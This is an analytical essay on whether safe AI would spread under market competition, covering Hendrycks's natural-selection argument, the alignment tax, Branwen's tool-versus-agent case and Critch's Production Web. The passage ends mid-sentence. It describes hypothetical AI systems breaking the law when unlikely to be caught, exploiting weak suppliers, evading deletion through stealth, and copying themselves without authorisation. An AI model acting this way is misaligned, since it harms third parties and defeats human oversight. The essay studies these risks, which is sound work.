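# Would Safe AI Win Out? Market Competition and the Removal of Human Oversight

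## Why a safe AI might exist and still not spread

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety is mostly about how to build a system that does not cause serious harm. Whether such a system would become widely used is a separate question. Companies, governments and households choose among rival systems, and a rival may cost less, work faster or accept jobs that the safe system refuses. If enough of them choose the rival, the safe system may do only a small share of the world's work, even if it behaves exactly as its makers hoped.

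The same worry applies to benevolent AI, a more ambitious idea than safe AI: a system that reliably acts for people's good, where a safe one merely avoids doing serious harm. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, put the worry in its barest form. Power wins competitions, and power is a different thing from goodness, so every chance to give up some goodness for some power may improve the odds of winning. Carlsmith offered this as a rough intuition and declined to define "competition" at all. Stated so loosely, it is hard to test, partly because it runs together three claims:

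- Less constrained AI systems displace safer ones. A constraint is a limit on how a system may pursue its task, such as "do not break the law".
- Unsupervised use of AI displaces supervised use.
- One or both of these changes harms people.

Any of these could be true without the others. A company could replace a scrupulous AI with a ruthless one and keep all its supervisors, or keep the scrupulous AI and dismiss the supervisors. Figures showing that firms have cut approval steps therefore provide evidence about who supervises AI, but very little about whether the AI itself has become less safe. Determining whether anyone is worse off requires separate evidence.

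### Who checks the invoices

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Such a system might pay a company's invoices by reading each one, matching it against the order and the delivery, picking a payment date and sending the money.

A human is in the loop if a clerk must approve every payment before the money moves. The human is on the loop if the system pays by itself while the clerk watches the outgoing payments and can halt one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats such arrangements, uses "off the loop" for a process that no person takes part in or oversees. Companies mix these arrangements. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* describes AI agents that resolve most problem invoices and send only the ambiguous ones to a person, so one department can have a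 human in the loop for an ambiguous invoice and nobody looking at an ordinary one.

The labels can also make an arrangement sound better supervised than it is. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, announced that its payment agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The agent prepares each batch, but a human or a separate system has to approve its release, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. The average batch held about 171 payments and $1.4 million. A manager who releases a whole batch with one click is in the loop but may not have looked at a single invoice. If the approver is another piece of software, no person is in the loop at that step. Crootof and colleagues deliberately define the human in the loop to include people who are ineffective, because lawmakers so often put people into automated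 processes without making sure they can do the job.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move up and down on request, no human has been in the loop since lifts stopped having operators, but if the task includes deciding which floor to go to, the passenger is still in the loop. Similarly, a company whose AI pays every bill without supervision may still have a person deciding what to buy.

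Human oversight adds wages and delays, and it limits how much work a company can process. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), a survey of accounts-payable departments, found that processing an invoice costs $9.84 and takes 8.2 days on average. At that rate, a company with 10,000 invoices a month spends about $98,000 a month on handling them. The cheapest and fastest fifth of departments have costs 79% lower than the rest and process more than 1.8 times as many invoices without human intervention. Lighter supervision may explain some of that gap, but these departments also receive more invoices electronically and have fewer exceptions (invoices with something wrong, 18.4% of the total on average). The $9.84 also covers all the handling, including work other than checking.

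Human review limits how far automated payments can scale. If a clerk needed, say, two minutes to check a payment properly, the 2,395 payments in Coupa's example would take about ten working days. Checking a hundred times as many in the same time would take a hundred times as many clerks, while the software could run on more computers. But a clerk who catches a duplicate invoice or a forged bank account saves the company money, so oversight can be a net cost or a net saving. Companies can also sometimes save money through automation while keeping the final check. Coupa reports that one customer spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week. This is a seller's figure from a single customer, but the saving came from the work of preparing payments, and the separate release step stayed in place.

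### How products come under selection

A company has a reason to drop a check if doing so saves money. But the practice will take over a market only if the companies or products with that trait multiply faster than the others. Biologists have a general account of when this happens, which also applies outside biology.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter (retention, or heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce more than others (differential fitness). While all three hold, the population will change. "Fitness" here means only how fast a variant is copied or adopted, not whether it is good for anyone. Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, points out that Lewontin's later version of the conditions is best read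 as a conditional statement about what to expect if a population meets them. We still have to check whether a given population does.

Two features of Lewontin's account matter for markets. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and accepted cultural inheritance. He also denied that selection needs scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are under selection. Neither strain is dying out, but the slower one makes up a shrinking share of the total. A safe AI could likewise gain customers every year and still become rare if its competitors grew faster.

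Lewontin also described laboratory experiments with RNA, a molecule that can be copied in a test tube, in which a trait's advantage depended on the environment. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage. Likewise, a safety feature that loses customers in one market might lose none in another, or might be necessary to sell at all where a regulator or an insurer insists on it.

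In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses web browsers to argue that competing products can meet the three conditions. Browsers differed in speed, security and features, and each version built on the one before. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome. Microsoft has since discontinued Explorer and now offers a browser that shares Chrome's underlying technology. Retention came from programmers keeping old code and a rival copying the winner, rather than from offspring in the ordinary sense.

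AI models have something closer to a family record. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and adapt each other's. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is retention. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would not produce that pattern, which suggests that developers kept altering models in the same directions. These included shifts towards permissive licences (occasionally in breach of the parent's terms), English-only models and shorter documentation.

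This is good evidence that AI models vary and pass on traits. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers took the traits from labels and descriptions attached to the models and did not test how the models behave. The number of descendants a model has also doesn't show how many people use it. It remains unclear whether being safe makes a model spread more slowly, and that depends largely on what must be given up to make it safe.

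### Safety cost and externality

Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer or user gives up in money, speed or capability to make a system safer. The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* describes a best case, in which the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, and a worst case, in which making the system safe destroys all its performance.

Leike's *Distinguishing Three Alignment Taxes* divides the alignment tax, the added burden of making an AI safe, into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike worked at OpenAI, and his figures come from its early language models. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. The training process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its tools and data. He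 proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the other one. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. The tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because GPT-3 had not been trained to be helpful. That comparison left out refusals and content restrictions, which are probably the safety measures that annoy customers most.

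Carlsmith separates the cost of giving an AI good aims from the cost of having it act on them, a distinction the word "tax" tends to blur. Training the invoice AI to be honest takes researchers and computing time, and better methods may make that cheap. But an honest AI will then tell a supplier who has undercharged by mistake, which loses its owner money. Better training can't remove that cost, because telling the supplier is part of being honest. Honesty might still be profitable if suppliers offer better terms to customers they trust.

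Who bears the harm matters as much as what safety costs. If the invoice AI sends money to the wrong account, the company that bought it loses the money and has good reason to switch to another. Suppose instead that the AI learns which small suppliers are too weak to complain and pays them months late. The company keeps its cash for longer, the AI's maker keeps a satisfied customer, and the suppliers bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. When the harm falls on others, buyers can choose carefully, get what they want and still spread a system that hurts people. Competition can also hurt the competitors themselves. In an arms race, as Carlsmith notes, each side would prefer that both had smaller arsenals, but each builds more because the other does.

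### Safe and unwatched, harmful and watched

The invoice example also shows that whether an AI is safe and whether humans oversee it are separate questions. An AI might pay every supplier fairly and on time with nobody watching. Another might squeeze suppliers while a manager approves each late payment because that is the policy. Oversight gives control to the overseer, who may not care about the suppliers' interests.

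Carlsmith makes a related distinction between doing work and directing it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care for their children directs it. People could in principle hand over nearly all the work to AI while their values still directed it, though Carlsmith thinks this picture is problematic in many ways. A market could even favour safe systems because they make few errors and remove their supervisors for the same reason, since a firm can save money by dismissing a clerk who has found no errors in a year.

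Four views recur on whether safe AI would spread. Hendrycks makes a Darwinian argument that less constrained AI systems will outcompete safer ones, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic AI. Others expect firms that remove human oversight to win, even if their AI is perfectly obedient. They build on Gwern Branwen's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI which acts has an economic edge over AI which only advises. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, doubt that the Darwinian argument is sound as it stands, and people who share their doubt expect human choice to favour helpful, obedient systems. Still others think that law or a single dominant developer can determine which systems spread and who supervises them, whatever competition would otherwise favour.

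## The view that less constrained AI outcompetes safe AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, bases the Darwinian argument on the claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He argues from biology and the history of AI rather than from an experiment, and he calls his central scenario speculative.

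In that scenario, companies begin by letting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) write emails and fix software. The agents get cheaper and better, so companies give them bigger jobs, such as designing the next car model, along with side-constraints like "don't lie" or "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies loosen the wording to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents do better, so rivals copy them. People check the agents' work less and less because the agents have gone months without a mistake. After enough rounds of copying, most of the agents in use descend from loosely constrained ones.

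### Why AI development meets the conditions for selection

Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention and differential fitness. Armies, companies and households want different things from AI, so developers will supply many kinds. Groups of different models also tend to make better decisions than a single model, so users have a reason to keep some variety. This argument assumes that many developers improve AI gradually. If one laboratory got far ahead and stayed there, there would be little variation for selection to act on.

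Hendrycks counts it as retention when a laboratory trains a new model from scratch but reuses designs, data and training environments that worked last time. A system is fitter, meaning more likely to spread, if it is useful, merely seems useful, or is hard to remove. A firm looking for savings will switch off an AI it can easily do without before one that runs half its operations.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats this case more briefly and stresses that selection spreads fitter technologies "for good and bad". That qualification matters because many things meet the three conditions. Hendrycks's examples include car designs, legal systems and musical genres, and he doesn't claim that all of them are dangerous. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act in the world, may one day manage without people, and compete with people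 directly. It is therefore harder to show which traits will spread than to show that AI evolves.

### Why a looser constraint might win

An AI willing to break the law has every option that a law-abiding AI has, and more. It can behave identically most of the time and break the law only when it benefits from doing so. Hendrycks concludes that less constrained agents will generally outperform more constrained ones. He also imagines an even looser rule, under which the AI may risk getting caught as long as the fines don't exceed the profits.

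Suppose an AI pays a company's invoices, and paying a supplier illegally late would save the company $10,000. If the fine is $50,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is $5,000, so paying late gains the company $5,000 on average. An AI with the rule "never break the law" passes up that gain, while a less constrained AI takes it. If the chance of getting caught rises to 30%, the expected fine becomes $15,000, and both AIs pay on time. The less constrained AI therefore does better in the first case and equally well in the second.

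The less constrained AI comes out ahead only if it judges the odds well. If it thinks the chance of getting caught is 10% when it is really 30%, its owner loses $5,000 on average each time it pays late, and would have done better with the rigid rule. The argument also depends on suppliers and insurers not rewarding strictness. If they do, a developer can advertise a strict constraint. Hendrycks writes "generally", which allows for such cases, and only evidence from real markets can show how common they are.

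If less constrained AI does have an advantage, a few conscientious developers can't remove it by building altruistic AI, because others can still sell the less constrained kind and buyers who prefer it will switch. Hendrycks contrasts this with an optimistic story in which a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI, makes it reliably beneficial and sells it at a price that discourages others from developing their own. Altruistic AI survives in this story because it has hardly any rivals. Hendrycks considers the story highly improbable, though he proposes remedies ranging from better training objectives to regulation.

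Hendrycks also argues that to dismiss natural selection as negligible, a sceptic would have to show that AI will adapt slowly, that there will not be many different agents and that competition will be weak. But a sceptic could accept fast adaptation, many agents and fierce competition and still disagree about the outcome, because fierce competition will spread careful AI if buyers want it.

### What Hendrycks means by selfishness

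Hendrycks defines selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". Altruism is the opposite, behaviour that increases the propagation of others. Neither requires a motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. They don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, since its carriers would leave fewer offspring. An AI can likewise be selfish in this sense without intending to spread itself.

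In this account, information is what spreads. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder looks altruistic, but it shares genetic information with the queen and its siblings, so its death helps that information survive. By the same logic, Hendrycks often calls an AI selfish if it is kind to other AIs but not to humans. His examples of selfish behaviour include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, a product that makes its users addicted, and an AI that helps engineers build more capable systems that are also harder to understand. A system may spread better by giving resources to its copies or sacrificing itself for them, so selfishness doesn't always mean hoarding power or avoiding shutdown.

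The definition of selfishness varies slightly between sources, which affects how alarming the conclusion is. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Pressures*, from the AI Safety Book, defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, without the word "often". Hendrycks elsewhere describes selfish organisms as those that tend to increase the chance of their own information spreading. Under that broader definition, a translation program that spreads because it translates well is selfish, so the claim that selection favours selfish AI is nearly true by definition and no cause for worry. The claim is worrying under the textbook's narrower definition, but it then needs evidence that harming people helps a system to spread.

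Hendrycks tries to supply part of that case by asking why animals and humans cooperate, and whether the same causes would make AI kind to people:

- **Reciprocity.** Animals and people help those who can repay them, or help in order to earn a good reputation. Hendrycks expects this to last only while humans have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, he notes, and AIs far more capable than people may find little reason to cooperate with us.
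- **Kinship.** A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread, because the relatives often carry it too. AIs have far more in common with one another than with people, so this would encourage them to favour each other.
- **Group competition.** Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones. But a group made up only of AIs may beat a mixed group once the humans add nothing to it.
- **Moral reasoning.** A wiser AI might discover that harming people is wrong. For this to protect us, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them. Hendrycks allows that all three might hold but thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on it.

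The points about reciprocity and groups matter most in a future where AI no longer depends on people. AI companies currently depend on paying customers, so reciprocity between people and the makers of AI should still work fairly well, at least for harms that customers notice.

Selection can also remove some dangers. In a well-known thought experiment, a powerful AI takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks such an AI would not compete very well against rivals without this obsession, because it would waste effort that they could put to better use.

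### From Deep Blue to ChatGPT

As historical evidence, Hendrycks cites AI researchers' move from symbolic programs, in which people write explicit rules, to deep learning, in which a network of artificial neurons learns from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a symbolic program that could play only chess. It searched more than 200 million moves a second, and engineers could inspect its rules and separate its parts. AlphaZero, a deep learning system from the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself millions of times an hour. After two hours it could beat typical human players, and it later surpassed Deep Blue. The same method also mastered Go.

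AlphaZero's designers could not read its reasoning as IBM's engineers could read Deep Blue's. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, went further by picking up abilities that nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its makers had tried to train it to refuse such requests. Hendrycks argues that people had less oversight of what the system learned at each step, and that they gave up this control because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

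The history shows researchers accepting less transparency in return for better performance, but it is much weaker evidence that competition was the reason. A laboratory with no rivals would have had the same motive to switch, because deep learning could do things that symbolic AI could not. Relaxing Deep Blue's safety standards, for example, would not have enabled it to play Go. A better test would be to compare two systems of similar ability and check whether the opaque one gained users because transparency was expensive.

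Transparency is also not the same as safety. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess, and transparent rules can still be cruel. ChatGPT also fits poorly with the view that restrained AI loses, since it became popular with restrictions in place, though they didn't always work.

Still, the distinction between competition eroding safety and a better method winning may not reassure people who care about transparency. If more capable systems are also more opaque, buyers who choose capability get the opacity as well. Biologists call traits that change together correlated traits, and they can appear in artificial markets too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that charged AI agents for the length of their output. The surviving agents became less accurate, although nothing in the market penalised accuracy.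 The move to deep learning supports the claim that people will give up a property useful for safety in exchange for enough performance, but it doesn't show that an AI willing to break the law beats an equally capable AI that isn't.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of Darwin outside biology with the Price equation, named after George Price, which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population. It makes no mention of genes, so it applies to anything that people copy or revise:

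$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, such as how strictly an AI obeys the law, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one period to the next. Fitness, $w$, is the number of copies each current copy leaves in the next period, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. The covariance term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, measures selection. It is positive if stricter systems spread faster and negative if they spread more slowly. In the other term, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a system and the new versions made from it, and $\mathrm{E}$ is an average over the population. This term covers every change between versions, including copying errors and deliberate redesign.

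Suppose half the AI copies in use are strict ($z = 1$) and half are loose ($z = 0$). Each strict copy leaves 1.0 copies in the next period and each loose copy leaves 1.1. Average fitness is 1.05 and the covariance is −0.025, so the selection term is about −0.024. With no redesign, the strict share falls from 50% to 47.6%.

Now suppose that, after a scandal, developers also tighten one in twenty of the new loose copies. The redesign term is then about +0.026, which slightly outweighs selection, and the strict share rises to 50.2%. If developers kept this up, the strict share would settle at 55%. If they tightened at least one in eleven loose copies every period, strict AI would take over the whole market even though loose AI had the higher fitness throughout. Redesign can just as easily lower the strict share, when developers loosen their systems to win back customers.

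The Price equation holds for any population, so it can't be used to predict which term will be larger. Hendrycks touches on this problem in an appendix, where he gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions that requires variation to be retained "without developmental bias". This means that new versions must not drift systematically away from their parents. Laufer and colleagues found such a drift among models on Hugging Face. Hendrycks presents the conditions as sufficient for evolution by selection, not necessary, so selection can still operate when there is drift. But the direction of selection alone no longer determines the outcome.

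AIs might also take over the work of redesign from humans. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems whose traits depend on how well earlier AIs designed and spread their descendants. He contrasts this with biology, where mutations are random. If AIs did the redesigning, the second term in the equation would reflect what they were trying to achieve.

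Boudry and Friederich object that people with foresight choose which AI systems to copy, and may well choose docile ones. Hendrycks replies that the people nominally in control often have little choice, because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees no useful distinction between artificial selection, in which people choose the traits they want, and natural selection, and he thinks nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. But he assumes that competitive pressure and human preferences conflict. A company that picks an honest AI because its customers insist on honesty is responding to competition and choosing a safe system at the same time.

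### How fast a small advantage adds up

Selection can turn a rare product into the usual one surprisingly quickly, provided its advantage lasts. Suppose a loose AI has 1% of all use and a strict AI has the other 99%. The ratio of loose to strict is 1 to 99. If that ratio grows by 10% every period, then after $t$ periods it is $1.1^t / 99$. The two systems are level when $1.1^t = 99$, which happens after about 48 periods. The result is very different if the advantage is smaller, absent or negative:

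| Change in the ratio per period | Loose share after 24 periods | After 48 periods | After 96 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 9.0% | 49.5% | 99.0% |
| +1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| −10% | 0.08% | 0.006% | under 0.001% |

With a 1% advantage, the loose AI would need about 462 periods to reach half. With no advantage, it would stay at 1%, apart from random variation. The advantage can also turn into a disadvantage. If the loose AI grew for 24 periods and regulators then began to catch offenders, shrinking the ratio by 10% a period, it would be back at 1% about 22 periods later. The advantage could disappear even without a new law, because loose AI had become common enough for suppliers and auditors to watch for it.

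How long this takes depends on the length of a period. If customers reconsider their choice every month, 48 periods is four years, but if they are tied to annual contracts, it is 48 years. Hendrycks emphasises that AI could pass through generations extremely fast, with systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Fast modification produces more variants to choose from, but it doesn't make customers switch any faster. In a market where people decide what to adopt, their decisions therefore limit how fast a variant can spread, a limit that bacteria don't face. An AI that could copy itself without waiting for a customer wouldn't face it either.

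### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may emerge soon. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, they report that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

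Farmers have kept control of the animals they breed for thousands of years, but Müller and colleagues doubt that AI breeders will do as well. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. First, farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on people's ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may also make it better at deceiving people and escaping. Second, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system get around the control, just as antibiotics led bacteria to evolve resistance and pesticides did the same in pests.

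A hypothetical example shows why strict but imperfect control could have this effect. Suppose a security team deletes programs that copy themselves without permission, removing 99% of the copies of an ordinary variant but only 98% of the copies of a slightly stealthier one. Out of a hundred copies of each, one ordinary copy and two stealthy copies survive. If both variants copy themselves equally often, the ratio of stealthy to ordinary copies doubles every round, and the stealthy variant grows from 1% to half of the population in about seven rounds. If the team deleted only 10% and 9%, also a difference of one percentage point, the stealthy variant would take more than 400 rounds to reach half.

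But the strict team may wipe out both variants before this matters. When it deletes 98% of the stealthy copies, each stealthy program must make about 50 copies a round to maintain its numbers. Imperfect control produces programs that are better at evading it only if the programs copy themselves fast enough to survive, differ in how well they evade control, and pass those differences on to their copies. An ordinary commercial model doesn't meet these requirements because it runs where its developer or customer installs it.

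Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios but thinks the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues concede that evolvable AI may only be beginning. They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make it possible to move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one. The experiments do not show that a population of such systems could survive outside the lab, where people would be hunting for them and computers would cost money to run.

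Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong while people are still in charge. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and behaviour in tests is a poor guide to rare disasters. If an AI does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. The developer may then copy that AI instead of a safer but slightly less useful one. Müller and colleagues credit Hendrycks in making this argument, so the two sources are not fully independent. For AI as companies sell it now, the argument is still stronger than the analogy with antibiotics, because it doesn't require any system to escape.

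The line between breeding and an ecosystem is also unclear. For example, a company might let an AI agent write instructions for new agents and keep the ones that earn the most, with an employee checking on them once a month. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.

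### Whether selfishness is the danger

Ramsey and Tao (2026) agree with Hendrycks that evolving AI is dangerous but disagree about the source of the danger. Their paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, and Pilgrim and colleagues count them among the writers who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

The examples above give some independent reasons to take their position seriously. The invoice AI that pays weak suppliers late serves its owner, so it isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks counts it as selfish because serving its owner at the suppliers' expense helps it spread. Someone who looked for danger only in AI that puts itself first would miss it. Other harms fall outside even his broad definition. The agents that lost accuracy in the simulated market gained nothing from being wrong, since the market rewarded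 them only for being brief. A rare catastrophic fault can also spread with a popular model without contributing to its popularity.

An AI that is selfish in Hendrycks's sense can still be harmless if it can spread only by pleasing people who understand what they are getting. Müller and colleagues' concern about resources still applies, because it doesn't depend on the AI having bad motives or great intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. Self-copying AI would use resources that people also depend on, and the HUN-REN Centre expects an efficient replicator to eventually divert some that are vital to our survival.

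The disagreement affects what developers should do. If selfishness were the only problem, making AI altruistic and keeping it that way would solve it. Developers would have to find out what else changes when they select for speed, low cost or capability, even in systems that aren't selfish, if harmful traits can also spread as by-products of useful ones.

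## The view that firms without human oversight win, even with obedient AI

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants may still end up working without human oversight, because its owner finds oversight too expensive. This view assumes only that companies lose business when they keep people in the loop, and that there is reason to think people are worse off without oversight. It doesn't depend on selection for selfish traits. Gwern Branwen made the argument for single tasks, Andrew Critch for whole companies, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues for economies, governments and culture.

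### Why AI that acts beats AI that advises

Branwen wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in reply to a safety proposal that developers build only "Tool AIs", which give information, while people approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. The driver then decides whether to take it. An "Agent AI" would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

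Branwen's economic argument begins with what buyers want. People ask for a route because they want to arrive, and for a share tip because they want the profit, so "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". This part has held up well. AI companies now try to make their systems act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk. But an AI that acts can still wait for permission, as Coupa's payment agent does. Branwen argues that the permission step will also go, mainly because it takes time.

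Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the total time and the AI's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

This can't exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ becomes. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the program can never run more than twice as fast.

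The same arithmetic applies to invoices. Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, and the AI starts out just as slow but improves:

| AI's time per invoice | Total with the clerk | Total without the clerk | Speed gained by removing the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 times |
| 12 seconds | 2 min 12 s | 12 seconds | 11 times |
| 1 second | 2 min 1 s | 1 second | 121 times |

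The clerk works as well as ever, but the company gives up more and more speed by keeping the check. Branwen concludes that a company may eventually replace the person even with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

How much this matters depends on how much a delay harms the firm. A trading firm that reacts two minutes late misses the trade. A company with 30 days to pay an invoice gains almost nothing by paying it two minutes sooner, and it can hire more clerks to work in parallel if the queue gets long. Dismissing the clerks would save their wages, but that saving doesn't grow 60-fold when the AI gets faster.

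Branwen adds that the person can become a source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Chess suits this argument unusually well, though, because everything that matters is on the board, while a clerk may know something about a supplier that isn't in the invoice.

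Branwen's other main argument is that agency makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up should learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also imitate a tool by declining to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps. This is a reason for developers to build agents, but customers still have little reason to remove supervisors, because an AI can look up a supplier's history without permission and still need permission to send money.

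The case for removing the person therefore comes down to four premises:

- Buyers want a job done, not advice on how to do it.
- AI keeps getting faster and better, while a human check takes as long as ever.
- A human check costs more than the mistakes it prevents.
- Rivals are free to drop the check.

The argument depends on the claim that a check costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose a clerk checks each invoice for $1 and always catches the AI's mistakes. If the AI makes a $1,000 mistake on one invoice in 200, the check saves an average of $5 per invoice, so a company that drops it loses money. If a better AI makes the same mistake on one invoice in 5,000, the check saves only 20 cents, and the company has good reason to drop it. But if the mistakes hurt suppliers instead of the company, catching them saves the company little or nothing, so it may drop the check while mistakes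 are still common.

A company could also keep people on only the few most important decisions. If the AI takes one second per invoice and a clerk spends two minutes checking one in a hundred, the average time is 2.2 seconds, about 55 times faster than checking them all. But if the AI then becomes a hundred times faster, the clerk can check only one in 10,000 if checking is to take the same share of the total time. Human review of routine work would shrink towards nothing, but people could still review large decisions. A company that pays a million invoices a day may change its payment policy only twice a year, and a meeting about the change would not delay payments. Branwen's argument is therefore much stronger against having a person approve every step than against having a person set the policy. Branwen also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption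 of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### When automated companies trade with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how the pressure might reach the people who set policy. "Multipolar" here means that there are many powerful actors and none is in charge. In the paper's main story, the Production Web, software first helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers then find it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with each other, because they can negotiate and deliver faster than companies run by people. Eventually the group can operate without outside supplies, and its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

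For a long time, people are pleased because the companies sell plentiful goods at very low prices, and regulators can't make a legal case that consumers have suffered. Payments move too fast for ordinary banks, so the companies switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which machines don't need.

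Critch then changes the details of the story but not the ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues no matter who carries out the steps. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going, so fixing or shutting down one company would not be enough to stop it.

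He also gives a military example in which a human in the loop makes no difference. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version of the example, the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, officers must give the order. But the officers have public instructions to retaliate whenever their system reports an attack, so a false alarm starts the same war in both versions.

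The Production Web needs these premises:

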